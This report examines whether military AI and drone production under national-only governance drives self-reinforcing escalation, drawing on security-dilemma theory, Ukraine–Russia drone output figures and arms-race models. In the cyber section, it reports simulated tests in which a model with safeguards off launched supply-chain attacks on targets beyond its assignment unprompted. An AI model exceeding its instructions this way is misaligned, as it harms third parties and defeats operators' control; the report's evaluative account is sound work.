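# Military AI and robotics under divided national governance: does escalation feed on itself, and which institutions could stop it?

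## The argument and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence mainly in two forms. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a drone might fly to an area, find a vehicle that matches a stored description and dive on it without anyone confirming the choice. A decision-support system is software that assesses intelligence, proposes targets or suggests options to a human who decides. For both, much of the debate concerns human control, meaning a person's real ability to understand, approve and stop a particular use of force. An officer who has ten seconds to accept a target and cannot see why the software proposed it has very little control, even with the authority to refuse.

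Governments largely write their own rules for military AI and robotics. Some scholars of international politics consider this dangerous, based on an argument that predates computers. When rivals arm for their own safety and no higher authority enforces limits, each sees the other's precautions as threats. If this argument holds for military AI, states will enter a cycle of arming and crises that none can leave on its own.

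### Five steps

Broken into parts that evidence can support or undermine separately, the argument runs:

1. Military AI and robots raise destructive capacity, which is how much damage an actor can do in a given time at a given cost.
2. The rules for these weapons stay national. This is fragmented governance: rules made state by state, with no body able to bind rival states or check their compliance.
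3. No state can be sure that its rival is holding back, so each builds more weapons and loosens its own rules.
4. More weapons under looser rules make crises between the rivals likelier or worse, and each crisis gives both sides a reason to arm further.
5. Only an institution that spans the rivals can break the cycle.

Time and cost belong in the definition of destructive capacity. A small drone adds little to what a single strike can do, but if a factory can make thousands of them for the price of a few aircraft, their owner can do more damage in a week. Escalation is a rise in the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict. Buying weapons in peacetime is not escalation in that sense, so the argument needs a separate reason for thinking that it leads to escalation.

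The claims about arming and crises are the hardest to establish because they are causal. The word "only" leaves the claim about institutions more open to a different objection. Someone could accept all the earlier claims and still expect the cycle to stop when one side runs out of money or when both come to fear retaliation.

### Three loops

The idea that escalation feeds on itself covers three processes that run at different speeds.

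| Loop | What happens | Timescale | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming loop | Each side's weapons growth causes the other's | Months and years | Dated budget, production and deployment figures for both rivals |
| Rule-weakening loop | Each side loosens its own limits on weapons because it expects the other to do so | A single change can take a day; a pattern takes years to show | Successive versions of national policies, and the reasons officials gave for changing them |
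| Crisis loop | Each side's military moves in a crisis provoke stronger moves by the other | Minutes to days | Close chronologies of real incidents; simulated crises |

Two arsenals can grow together without forming an arming loop. Both sides may be responding to cheaper components, or to the same lesson from a war elsewhere. Even if each side responds to the other, the responses may shrink each time until the growth stops. Mathematical models of arms races give the conditions under which that happens.

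The rule-weakening loop does not require either side to build anything. It can start when one side merely expects its rival to loosen its rules, so even a false rumour could set it off. It is also the hardest of these processes to observe from outside, because armed forces keep many of their operating rules secret.

A crisis loop can start between states whose arsenals have not changed in years. Whether one starts depends on crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first in a crisis. Each side can wait if it believes its weapons will survive an attack, but a minor incident becomes dangerous if either side believes it will lose its weapons by waiting. Two governments could therefore race to arm for decades without a serious crisis, or enter one with small, old arsenals. Proving that an arming loop exists does not prove that a crisis loop does, and the argument needs to establish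 both loops and a link between them.

### Herz and the security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the underlying mechanism in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living side by side without being "organized into a higher unity" must worry about attack, so they acquire power to be safe. Their neighbours, now less safe, prepare for the worst and acquire power too. The process has no natural end because no group among competitors ever feels entirely secure. In a security dilemma, then, steps a state takes for its own defence make its rival less secure. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists building armaments, putting forces on alert and forming alliances as examples of such steps. Building armaments takes years and putting forces on alert takes hours, so the concept covers both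 the arming loop and the crisis loop.

Herz dated the security dilemma to the dawn of history, so AI cannot be its original cause. Rivals without a common authority already faced it when they had only spears. New weapons can make defeat worse, speed up the cycle, or make a rival's intentions harder to read.

As Stirk (2005) explains in *John H. Herz*, Herz traced the fear to uncertainty about what others intend and did not assume that everyone wants to dominate. Later theorists blurred this distinction. Stirk sides with Glenn Snyder, who objected to John Mearsheimer's version of the theory because it is hard to see any dilemma if all states want to expand and correctly believe this of each other. For military AI, the distinction determines what an institution could achieve, because inspectors can reassure a government that arms out of fear but have much less to offer one that arms to take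 its neighbour's territory.

Herz's second argument was that a sovereign state rested on its ability to defend its territory, which he called its "hard shell". In his account, economic blockade, ideological penetration and air warfare had cracked the shell, and nuclear weapons bypassed it. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he concluded that the meaning and function of the nation-state as the basic unit of protection "have become doubtful". A footnote traces the worry to 1783, when Benjamin Franklin watched a balloon rise over Paris and asked what prince could afford to cover his country with troops against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. Cheap drones revive Franklin's problem of paying to defend everywhere against an attacker who can arrive anywhere.

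Another footnote describes how a crisis can go wrong even when everyone involved wants to avoid war. Each side means to act rationally but cannot be sure that the other will, so it allows for an irrational attack, and then for the other side doing the same. Policy comes to depend on an endless series of guesses about what each side believes the other believes, until "no sane calculations are any longer feasible". Herz was writing about nuclear deterrence between two powers. Software that reacts faster than a leader can be briefed gives each side one more thing to guess about.

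Eleven years later Herz (1968), in *The Territorial State Revisited*, withdrew some of what he had said about the state's decline. According to Stirk, he called the earlier essay somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality", such as intercontinental missiles making foreign bases less important, but doubted that this territoriality would come in time. Other realists, who explain world politics by power and insecurity, rejected his view of nuclear weapons altogether. Robert Jervis judged that the weapons in effect favoured the defence, since no attacker could escape retaliation, and Mearsheimer thought that the superpowers would probably have feared each other more without them. Their objection also applies to the argument here. Greater destructive capacity does not by itself make crises worse; the effect depends on whether the new weapons reward the side that strikes first or guarantee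 that the victim can strike back.

### Deudney and Bostrom

Daniel Deudney, a political theorist at Johns Hopkins University, turned Herz's doubt about the state into a general claim about scale. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that security requires people to avoid both anarchy and hierarchy, and that technology has enlarged the area over which they must do so. A region needs common restraints once weapons can reach everyone in it, and the same is true of the planet.

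He condensed the case in an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016). Nuclear weapons have made the whole world interdependent in violence, so one should expect either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy. The usual exit is closed. States used to form when one group overpowered the rest, but nuclear weapons have made rivals easy to destroy and hard to conquer, and no outside enemy exists to unite them. What Deudney proposes instead is a growing set of binding mutual restraints, together with fewer weapons held at lower readiness. (World authority as a remedy has its own critics; Campbell Craig objects that Deudney's version would amount to a Pax Americana.)

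Deudney had once thought, as many did, that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform. By 2016 he was less confident, and feared that it might instead bring a long period of further arming and use. The argument about military AI includes a similarly pessimistic claim, that each crisis justifies more weapons. The optimistic view is a serious alternative, since frightened governments sometimes negotiate.

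The more recent *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) adds that when laboratories keep producing new weapons, rivals are on an "escalator of violent empowerment" that they can neither leave nor control, and every arms agreement starts to go out of date as soon as they sign it. Deudney also sorts thinking about nuclear weapons into three schools, which fit military AI fairly well. The "repair" school holds that better strategy and forces are enough. The "reform" school relies on deterrence, steadied by diplomacy and arms control among states that otherwise stay as they are. The "revolution" school wants to change the system of states itself. An institution that spans the rivals could be as modest as a treaty with inspectors, so reformers can accept the fifth step without wanting a world government. The repair school rejects even the treaty,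 and Deudney quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who called arms control "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible".

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, generalises the problem beyond any particular weapon. In what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", states have limited means of preventing crimes by individuals and small groups, the world has limited means of solving problems that need global coordination, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause great harm if they could. He hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity moves far enough out of this condition. One of his cases, close to the subject of this report, is a technology that gives powerful states both the means to cause such devastation and an incentive to use it,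 for instance because striking first is safe. That case depends on weak global governance. Weak policing becomes relevant only if autonomous weapons become cheap and simple enough for small groups to use on a large scale.

### Garcia, and two meanings of fragmentation

Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University and a member of an international commission on military AI, comes close to stating the whole argument as it applies to military AI in the Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Garcia 2026). In her account, AI lets forces process information and respond faster, which pushes adversaries to build the same capability to keep up. States keep their capabilities secret, so outsiders cannot judge their intentions, and the opacity "fuels worst-case assumptions". This secrecy is a specific and plausible cause of the uncertainty Herz described,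 since an observer can count missiles in a photograph but cannot see what a drone's software permits.

Garcia warns that in a crisis, systems that speed up operations may leave leaders feeling that they must authorise a response before they understand what has happened. She sees the greatest danger where AI feeds into nuclear early warning and command. She also notes that supporters expect faster decisions, more accurate targeting and fewer casualties. She touches on the rule-weakening loop only indirectly, when she warns that competition could push states to field systems before they have tested them enough. Most of the chapter's causal claims are about what "could" or "may" happen, and the chapter is better read as a statement of the argument than as a test of it.

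Garcia calls the governance of military AI fragmented, meaning mainly that several processes run side by side with little coordination: talks among government experts at the United Nations, a political declaration on responsible use, and a series of international summits. Some uses of AI fall under several frameworks and others under none. Herz's groups without a higher unity have a different problem, which is that they share no authority at all. Garcia also complains that no single authoritative body exists and that states face no penalty for ignoring voluntary principles. That complaint involves both problems, and the two are easy to confuse.

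The lack of an authority that can bind rival governments and the spread of talks across many forums can each occur without the other. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, includes the major military powers, but it decides by consensus, so any of them can block a rule. Abolishing every other forum would simplify diplomacy but leave each government as unsure of its rivals as before. Two rivals with a binding agreement and good verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply, could live with a dozen overlapping summits. Diplomats disagree about whether one forum works better than many, but the second and third steps of the argument depend on the missing authority.

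A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. It might slow a crisis loop but not an arming loop.

### What would count against each step

The claim about destructive capacity would fail if defences improved as fast as the weapons, so that damage per day and per dollar stayed level while production rose sharply. Greater accuracy can reduce the harm from each strike, but it also lets an attacker hit more targets with the same stock of munitions, so total harm is the better measure.

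Only a binding limit on military AI that covers actual rivals and lets them check on each other would count against the claim that rules stay national. A treaty among states that never threatened one another would not count, nor would similar wording in national policies that each government can rewrite on its own.

The claim about mutual arming could be wrong in more ways. One rival might expand while the other does not respond. Purchases might be driven by domestic budgets, industrial lobbying or a war with a third country. A government might keep strict rules for years after its rival dropped them, which would be evidence against the rule-weakening loop in particular. Or a government might be well informed about its rival and arm anyway, because it wants something that only force can get. In that case arsenals would still grow, but uncertainty would not be the reason.

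The argument predicts that crises will be more frequent or more severe between states with more of these weapons and looser rules than between comparable states without them. Evidence that these crises are no worse, or are milder, would count against it. They could be milder because a government that loses a drone has no crew deaths to avenge. The claim that crises lead to further arming would be weaker if frightened governments usually responded to a crisis with talks and limits.

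Successful treaties can show that a shared institution is able to break the cycle, but they cannot prove that only a shared institution can. A single clear case of rivals who stopped racing without one, through unilateral restraint, secure deterrents or a tacit understanding, would refute that claim as a general rule. Its defenders would then have to explain why military AI is different. If rivals kept racing inside a shared institution, the claim could still be true, but the case for such an institution as a remedy would be much weaker.

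## Production and budget figures for military AI and robots

The first step of the argument concerns how much damage is done in a given time at a given cost. Governments do not publish that figure, and the nearest substitute is a count of what factories make. Most counts cover Ukraine and Russia, which have been at full-scale war since 2022, and nearly all of those come from the two governments. Both governments benefit from looking productive. Ukraine also benefits from making Russia look productive, because it asks allies to pay for Ukrainian factories.

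### Drone output since 2022

Ukrainian totals differ partly because they cover different drones. The lowest series, in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025), comes from StateWatch's summary of a report by the former Ministry of Strategic Industries. It covers only state-approved models and leaves out drones that charities, city councils and military units ordered themselves. Those orders probably made up most of the total in 2022. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts that year's output of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset, at 3,000 to 5,000, more than the ministry's 1,200 for drones of every kind. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives a higher series that starts in 2023.

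Russia does not disclose detailed production data, as ThePrint notes. Vladimir Putin has given round totals for 2023 and 2024, reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to increase drone production tenfold, Putin claims* and by The Moscow Times (2025). The numbers for later years come mostly from Ukrainian officers who cite their own intelligence.

| Year | Ukraine | Who reports it | Russia | Who reports it |
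|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | StateWatch, from ministry data | No total disclosed | – |
| 2023 | 415,030 or 800,000 | StateWatch; Euromaidan Press | About 140,000 delivered | Putin |
| 2024 | 1.7 or 2.2 million | StateWatch; Euromaidan Press | 1.4 to 1.5 million | Putin |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | Euromaidan Press | 2 million or about 4 million, FPVs only | Ukrainian intelligence; Ukrainian General Staff |
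| 2026 | 7 million planned, or 10 million a year | Deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev; President Zelensky | 7.3 million planned, FPVs only | General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief |

Ukraine's output of state-approved drones rose from 1,200 in 2022 to 1.7 million in 2024, a factor of about 1,417. The average yearly factor is the square root of that, about 37.6, or growth of roughly 3,660% a year. This average is far from the growth in either year, because output multiplied by 346 in 2023 and by 4.1 in 2024. Any growth rate that starts from 2022 mostly reflects how few drones had state approval at the time.

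The higher series is a better guide to the trend. Output grew by a factor of 2.75 in 2024 and about 1.8 in 2025, and Boev's plan for 2026 implies 1.75. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* expect only 5 or 6 million drones in 2026, a factor of 1.25 to 1.5. Zelensky's July statement, reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), would mean that growth had sped up again, to a factor of 2.5. The lower numbers deserve more trust, because Ukrainian officials have often quoted capacity rather than output. In 2025 the industry reportedly had capacity for more than 8 million drones but built about half that many.

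The Russian figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. Ukrainian intelligence first said that Moscow was aiming for 2 million FPVs, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025*. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Ukraine's General Staff put Russia's plan for the year at over 7 million, "3 million more than last year", which implies about 4 million for 2025. A Russian research centre cited by The Moscow Times found that drone output in May 2025 was 1.6 times the 2024 monthly average. Applying that ratio to Putin's figure of 1.5 million gives a rough estimate of 2.4 million drones of all types a year, so output would have had to rise very steeply in the second half of 2025 to reach 4 million FPVs.

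Growth continued into 2026. Federal statistics in News Times' *Russian aircraft production surges as Putin pivots to drone war* (2026) show that output of the whole aircraft sector, including manned planes, was 117% higher in April than a year earlier. In July a deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that drone deliveries to troops had more than doubled compared with 2025 but gave no number, according to Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026). Doubling 2.4 million gives about 5 million. Syrskyi announced in May that the plan was for 7.3 million FPVs, according to Romanenko's *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (2026). That figure is possible but may well be a ceiling.

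Both arsenals have grown, and some official statements fit an arming loop. Krivoruchko said the deliveries were meant to ensure superiority over the enemy. Syrskyi said the Russians had copied Ukraine by creating a separate branch for unmanned systems, according to Ukrinform's *Syrskyi*. But the war uses up drones every day, and each side would need replacements even if the other's output did not grow. Ukraine also had a motive that had little to do with Russian drones. In *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine explains that FPVs appeared at the front in 2023 in response to a shortage of artillery shells.

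Production of ground robots started later. Ukrainian firms built 2 in 2022, 200 in 2023 and 3,000 in 2024, according to ministry figures reported by Interfax-Ukraine. The armed forces received nearly 15,000 in 2025, according to *Denys Shmyhal*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Most of the jobs the ministry lists for them are supply, evacuation of the wounded, reconnaissance, patrols and work with mines. Some models carry weapons, but a robot that hauls ammunition adds to destructive capacity only indirectly, by keeping a position supplied and its soldiers alive.

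### Unit costs and the cost of interception

Just Security reports that an FPV drone costs $300 to $400 and Ukraine's most expensive long-range drones cost about $400,000. Western missiles such as the American ATACMS cost more than $1 million each. In the most lopsided case so far, the "Spiderweb" operation of June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones worth about $117,000 in total to damage or destroy more than 40 Russian aircraft valued at over $7 billion. A typical drone does far less damage for its cost, since few targets are as valuable as a parked bomber, and an air force that has lost some can move or shelter the rest.

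The cost of defence has changed even more than the cost of attack. Russia's main long-range weapon is the Iranian-designed Shahed, a one-way attack drone that costs up to $50,000. A Patriot missile, which Ukraine could use to shoot one down, costs more than $3 million, at least 60 times as much. Patriots are also scarce: Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced type last year, while Ukraine fired about 700 in four winter months. At these prices and production rates, an attacker using Shaheds can exhaust a defender that relies on Patriots.

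The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs about $2,500, a twentieth of the price of the most expensive Shaheds. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, and in February such drones accounted for 70% of the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down in the Kyiv region. One two-person crew shot down 23 in a single engagement. The full cost of an interception also includes misses and crews. Even so, interceptor drones give the defender a cost advantage against Shaheds, against which Patriots looked hopelessly expensive.

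That advantage may not last. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, estimates that Russia makes 3,000 to 4,000 jet-powered strike drones a month and is storing them for winter, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Ukraine will need more expensive interceptors if the cheapest cannot catch these faster drones.

### American budgets, Chinese parts and civilian technology

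The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted by Euromaidan Press, which is one for every forty that Ukraine made in 2025. Its Drone Dominance programme is meant to supply the military with modern, affordable drones. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has added a $500 million challenge for longer-range strike drones to the programme's second round, Defense Daily reported alongside *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. That would buy 10,000 drones at the top price of a Shahed, and is 0.05% of a defence budget that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel expected to end up near $1 trillion. The challenge is only part of what Washington spends on autonomy, but US drone orders so far are small by Ukrainian standards. *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026)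 reports a recent order for 1,320 FPVs from a Ukrainian company. American engineers needed only months to copy the Shahed from wreckage, so the low output is probably due more to low demand than to a lack of skill.

TechRadar reports that China is usually estimated to make about 2 million drones a year, mostly beginners' models for civilians, but doesn't say whose estimate this is. Even an accurate count of finished drones would understate China's position. Just Security reports that almost 89% of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components. Russian production depends on Western components, some of which arrive through intermediaries in China, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology*. Chinese suppliers could therefore expand military production quickly, and Beijing could slow output in both Ukraine and Russia by tightening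 exports, without a treaty between the two. Supply to Ukraine has been tightening since 2023.

Private firms do most of the building in Ukraine. The number of new companies registering in the aircraft industry, which drone makers now dominate, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, with another 107 in the first four months of 2025, according to the Polish think tank OSW (2025). The state places orders and pays subsidies, and private companies supply about 90% of the FPVs. Much of the technology began as a civilian product. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose firms make some of Ukraine's best-known AI drones, previously sold pet cameras, as he told NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Investigators who opened two Russian drones found an Nvidia minicomputer that retails from $249 and is sold to students, developers and startups, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone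 picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Defence budgets don't include the investment that produced that computer, so military spending on AI understates the resources behind these weapons.

Cyber weapons are not made in countable units, so test results have to stand in for production figures. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months on a benchmark from the research organisation METR. In September, The Next Web reported on the institute's simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they get from someone else, on targets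 outside its assignment and without being asked, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates reflect both skill and a tendency to exceed instructions, and simulated attacks are weak evidence of the damage a model could do to a defended network. Still, the rates suggest that cyber capacity can grow much faster than military capacity that depends on motors and explosives.

### How much of the output is autonomous

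Most of the millions of drones in these totals are FPVs. A person flies the basic type by radio or fibre-optic cable until it hits something. Neither government publishes the share that can do more than this. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported in November 2026 that humans still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza. That fairly describes most of these weapons, but no longer all of them, as the Russian drones described below show.

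Partial autonomy is now routine. The operator finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. In Azhnyuk's Lupynis drone, which dozens of Ukrainian units use, an onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Because a person has chosen the target, a drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon system as defined earlier. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times, but gave no starting number. If the total number of successful strikes stayed about level, AI guided at most a tenth of them in January, and its share by September could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly all. The share is probably higher for long-range drones, which fly beyond reliable radio contact.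 Aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap told 24 Kanal in *Бьют на 2000 километров* that all of Ukraine's long-range drones now carry AI.

A drone is fully autonomous when no person designates its target. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drones had no radio link to their operators. The software in one of them apparently selected propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise, but the drone missed them and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. By October, Beskrestnov was saying that Ukrainian forces detected dozens of Russian drones a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector that could identify targets on their own.

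Even fifty such drones a day would come to about 18,000 a year, or a quarter of one percent of the 7.3 million FPVs that Russia reportedly plans. The estimate could be too low, since other sectors may have more, or too high, since a drone able to choose a target does not always do so. The Associated Press similarly reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 21 November 2026) that drones able to strike independently have not been widely deployed, though activists say they have been used in some instances. Bondar also judged, in Defense Daily, that the technology remained short of its promise. The growth in output since 2022 has therefore been overwhelmingly in weapons that people steer or aim. Adding autonomy to them later may cost little, since it takes software and a small computer.

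### From output to destructive capacity

Monthly Russian casualties from Ukraine's drones changed little between January and September 2026, according to figures from Ukraine's defence ministry. *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) reports 29,572 soldiers killed or wounded in January and 32,739 in September, with between about 26,000 and 34,000 in every full month in between. The average for July to September was only 3% above the average for January to March. If damage rose in proportion to drone output, the increase should have been far larger. The ministry says it has video of every hit, but it is a belligerent counting its enemy's losses.

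Several things could explain the flat line in casualties. Drone output may have grown less during the year than officials claim. Russian assault groups have also shrunk from dozens of men to a few, according to Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, in UA.News, which leaves drone pilots fewer people to hit. Some drones now observe, carry supplies or shoot down other drones. Casualty counts also leave out vehicles, depots and the ground that an army cannot cross because drones are watching it, so the drones' real effect may have grown while casualties stayed level.

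Much of the earlier rise in drone use was substitution for artillery. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, credits drones with 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The security council's January figure was 60%, but it counts losses rather than strikes and covers only FPVs. By either figure, drones now do work that artillery would have done if Ukraine had had enough shells, so total firepower has grown less than drone use.

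Countermeasures have multiplied as well. Ukrainian production of jammers and other electronic-warfare equipment rose from 98 units in 2023 to more than 34,000 in 2024, according to the same ministry data that show approved drones up about fourfold. According to Syrskyi, Russia was deploying four more regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries against Ukrainian strike drones in May 2026. Fibre-optic drones, which radio jamming cannot stop, reportedly miss as much as 80% of the time, according to Airforce Technology. Ukraine says it shot down 408,000 Russian drones in just under ten months of 2026 (*Since beginning of year, Defense Forces have neutralized 408,000 Russian drones*, 2026). Many new drones therefore only replace losses.

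Decoys also inflate the totals. Ukrainian intelligence said that about 34,000 of the 79,000 long-range drones Russia planned for 2025 were decoys, according to a report carried by Espreso (2025). A decoy does almost no damage, but it can draw an air defense missile away from a real threat.

Long-range strikes nevertheless give the first step of the argument its best support. Russia had launched more than 34,000 drones and decoys at Ukraine by the autumn of 2025, nearly nine times as many as in the same period of 2024, while the share that Ukraine destroyed fell from 93% to 88%, according to New York Times figures in UNITED24 Media's *Russia produces 30,000 attack drones annually* (2025). The number that got through therefore rose about fifteenfold, from roughly 260 (7% of about 3,800) to about 4,100 (12% of 34,000). That multiple is approximate, because some of the launches were decoys and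 the percentages are averages. Defences did not keep up with production in that period, and the interceptor drones that Ukraine was building in large numbers by early 2026 came too late to affect these figures.

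## Mathematical models of arms races and crises

Mathematical models are useful for working out how strongly rivals must react to each other for an escalation loop to keep going, and what would stop it. Drone output has risen in both Ukraine and Russia, but neither these models nor the rising totals alone can show whether each side's growth causes the other's.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes it as follows:

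dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two countries, A and B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those arms grow. Three things determine each rate:

- Reaction (ky and lx). The larger k is, the faster A builds for each unit of arms that B has. B's reaction to A is l.
- Fatigue (−ax and −by). A country's own arms slow its further growth, for instance because they are expensive.
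- Grievance (g and h). This is a constant push to arm, whatever the rival has.

Suppose neither arsenal is changing, and A then permanently adds one unit. B builds until its extra fatigue cancels its extra reaction, which happens after l/b units. A responds to each of those with k/a units, so its original unit leads it to add kl/ab more. Each round is kl/ab times the size of the last, so the growth dies out if that fraction is below one, and the rounds get larger if it is above one. The race therefore settles when ab > kl, as solving the equations in full confirms. A's arms then settle at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), and B's at (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

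As an example, take two identical countries that start with no arms, with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 1, and measure time in years.

| Reaction (k = l) | Arms of each after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | None |
| 0.60 | 6.5 | 17.2 | 190.9 | None |

Raising the reaction by an eighth, from 0.40 to 0.45, doubles the ceiling, and at 0.60 there is no ceiling. The first three cases look much alike after five years, even though the first two will level off and the third will not. Four or five years of drone totals are therefore too few to tell whether the race between Ukraine and Russia will level off, even if all the growth came from mutual reaction.

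A third rival makes an arms race harder to stop. If three countries each react at 0.40 to each of the other two, each country's total reaction is 0.80, which exceeds its fatigue of 0.50, so the buildup has no upper limit. Smith notes that, in general, a race among three countries can be unstable even if each pair would be stable on its own. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore fail to stabilize a race that also includes Russia.

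One country can also stop a race without the other's help, because stability depends on the product of the two reactions. If B keeps reacting at 0.60 while A cuts its reaction to 0.20, B's arms level off at about 8.5 and A's at about 5.4. A has to accept a smaller arsenal than B's, which many governments would refuse to do, but in the model, stopping the race this way does not require an institution that spans both countries.

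### What technology and governance might change

Cheap drones probably lower a and b, since each extra weapon takes less out of the budget, and that makes a runaway race more likely. Secrecy may raise k and l if governments prepare for the worst they can imagine, as Garcia argues they do. Better civilian components act more like g and h, because they let both countries expand regardless of what the other does. War reduces stocks, since an army that fields more drones also loses more of them.

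Verification could lower k and l by letting governments respond to what a rival has rather than to what it might have. Diplomacy could lower g and h by settling the dispute behind the race. If goodwill replaced grievance entirely, so that g = h = −1, the outcome of the runaway case with reactions of 0.60 would depend on the size of the arsenals. Two equal arsenals above 10 would still grow without limit, but two below 10 would shrink to nothing, so a single cut deep enough to bring both below 10 could turn the race into disarmament.

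The directions of these effects are plausible, but their sizes are hard to estimate even for older weapons. Smith points out that the coefficient *a* could represent fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves towards a target, and the equation would look the same in each case. Richardson tested the model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because of domestic pressure in each country, or because both are responding to a third. Surveys of later work found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

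Software may also break the assumption that each addition to a force yields no more than the last. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, whose argument Smith reports, held that new military technologies can bring increasing returns. A race can then settle at either a high or a low level of arms, and arms control might move the rivals from one to the other. Targeting software plausibly has increasing returns, because an army that has paid to develop it can copy it onto thousands of drones for almost nothing.

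The model also leaves out choice. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They don't include a decision to use force either, so a runaway race in the model could end in bankruptcy as easily as in war. Statistical evidence is needed to determine whether real arms races tend to precede wars.

### Cheating and the time it takes to detect it

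The prisoner's dilemma adds choice by having two states each decide whether to arm or hold back. A state receives T, the temptation payoff, if it arms while the other holds back; R, the reward, if both hold back; and P, the punishment, if both arm. A state that holds back while the other arms receives the lowest payoff. In a single round, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm even though both prefer R to P.

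Repetition makes restraint possible, as the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other cheating and then arms for good, and that cheating goes undetected for n periods. A cheater receives T for those n periods and P in every period afterwards. A state that complies receives R throughout. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Adding up both streams and multiplying by 1 − δ, compliance pays when

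R ≥ (1 − δⁿ)T + δⁿP, or, rearranged, δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.50 if the other state detects cheating after one period, 0.71 if it takes two periods, and 0.84 if it takes four. A government with δ = 0.8 a year would comply if it expected its rival to detect cheating within three years, but not if it expected detection to take four.

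This makes precise the complaint that weapons develop faster than governance. The key quantity is how much a cheater can gain before its rival finds out and responds. Slower inspection increases n, and faster production increases T because the cheater gets further ahead in the same time. If T rises from 5 to 7 and detection still takes two periods, the required δ rises from 0.71 to 0.82.

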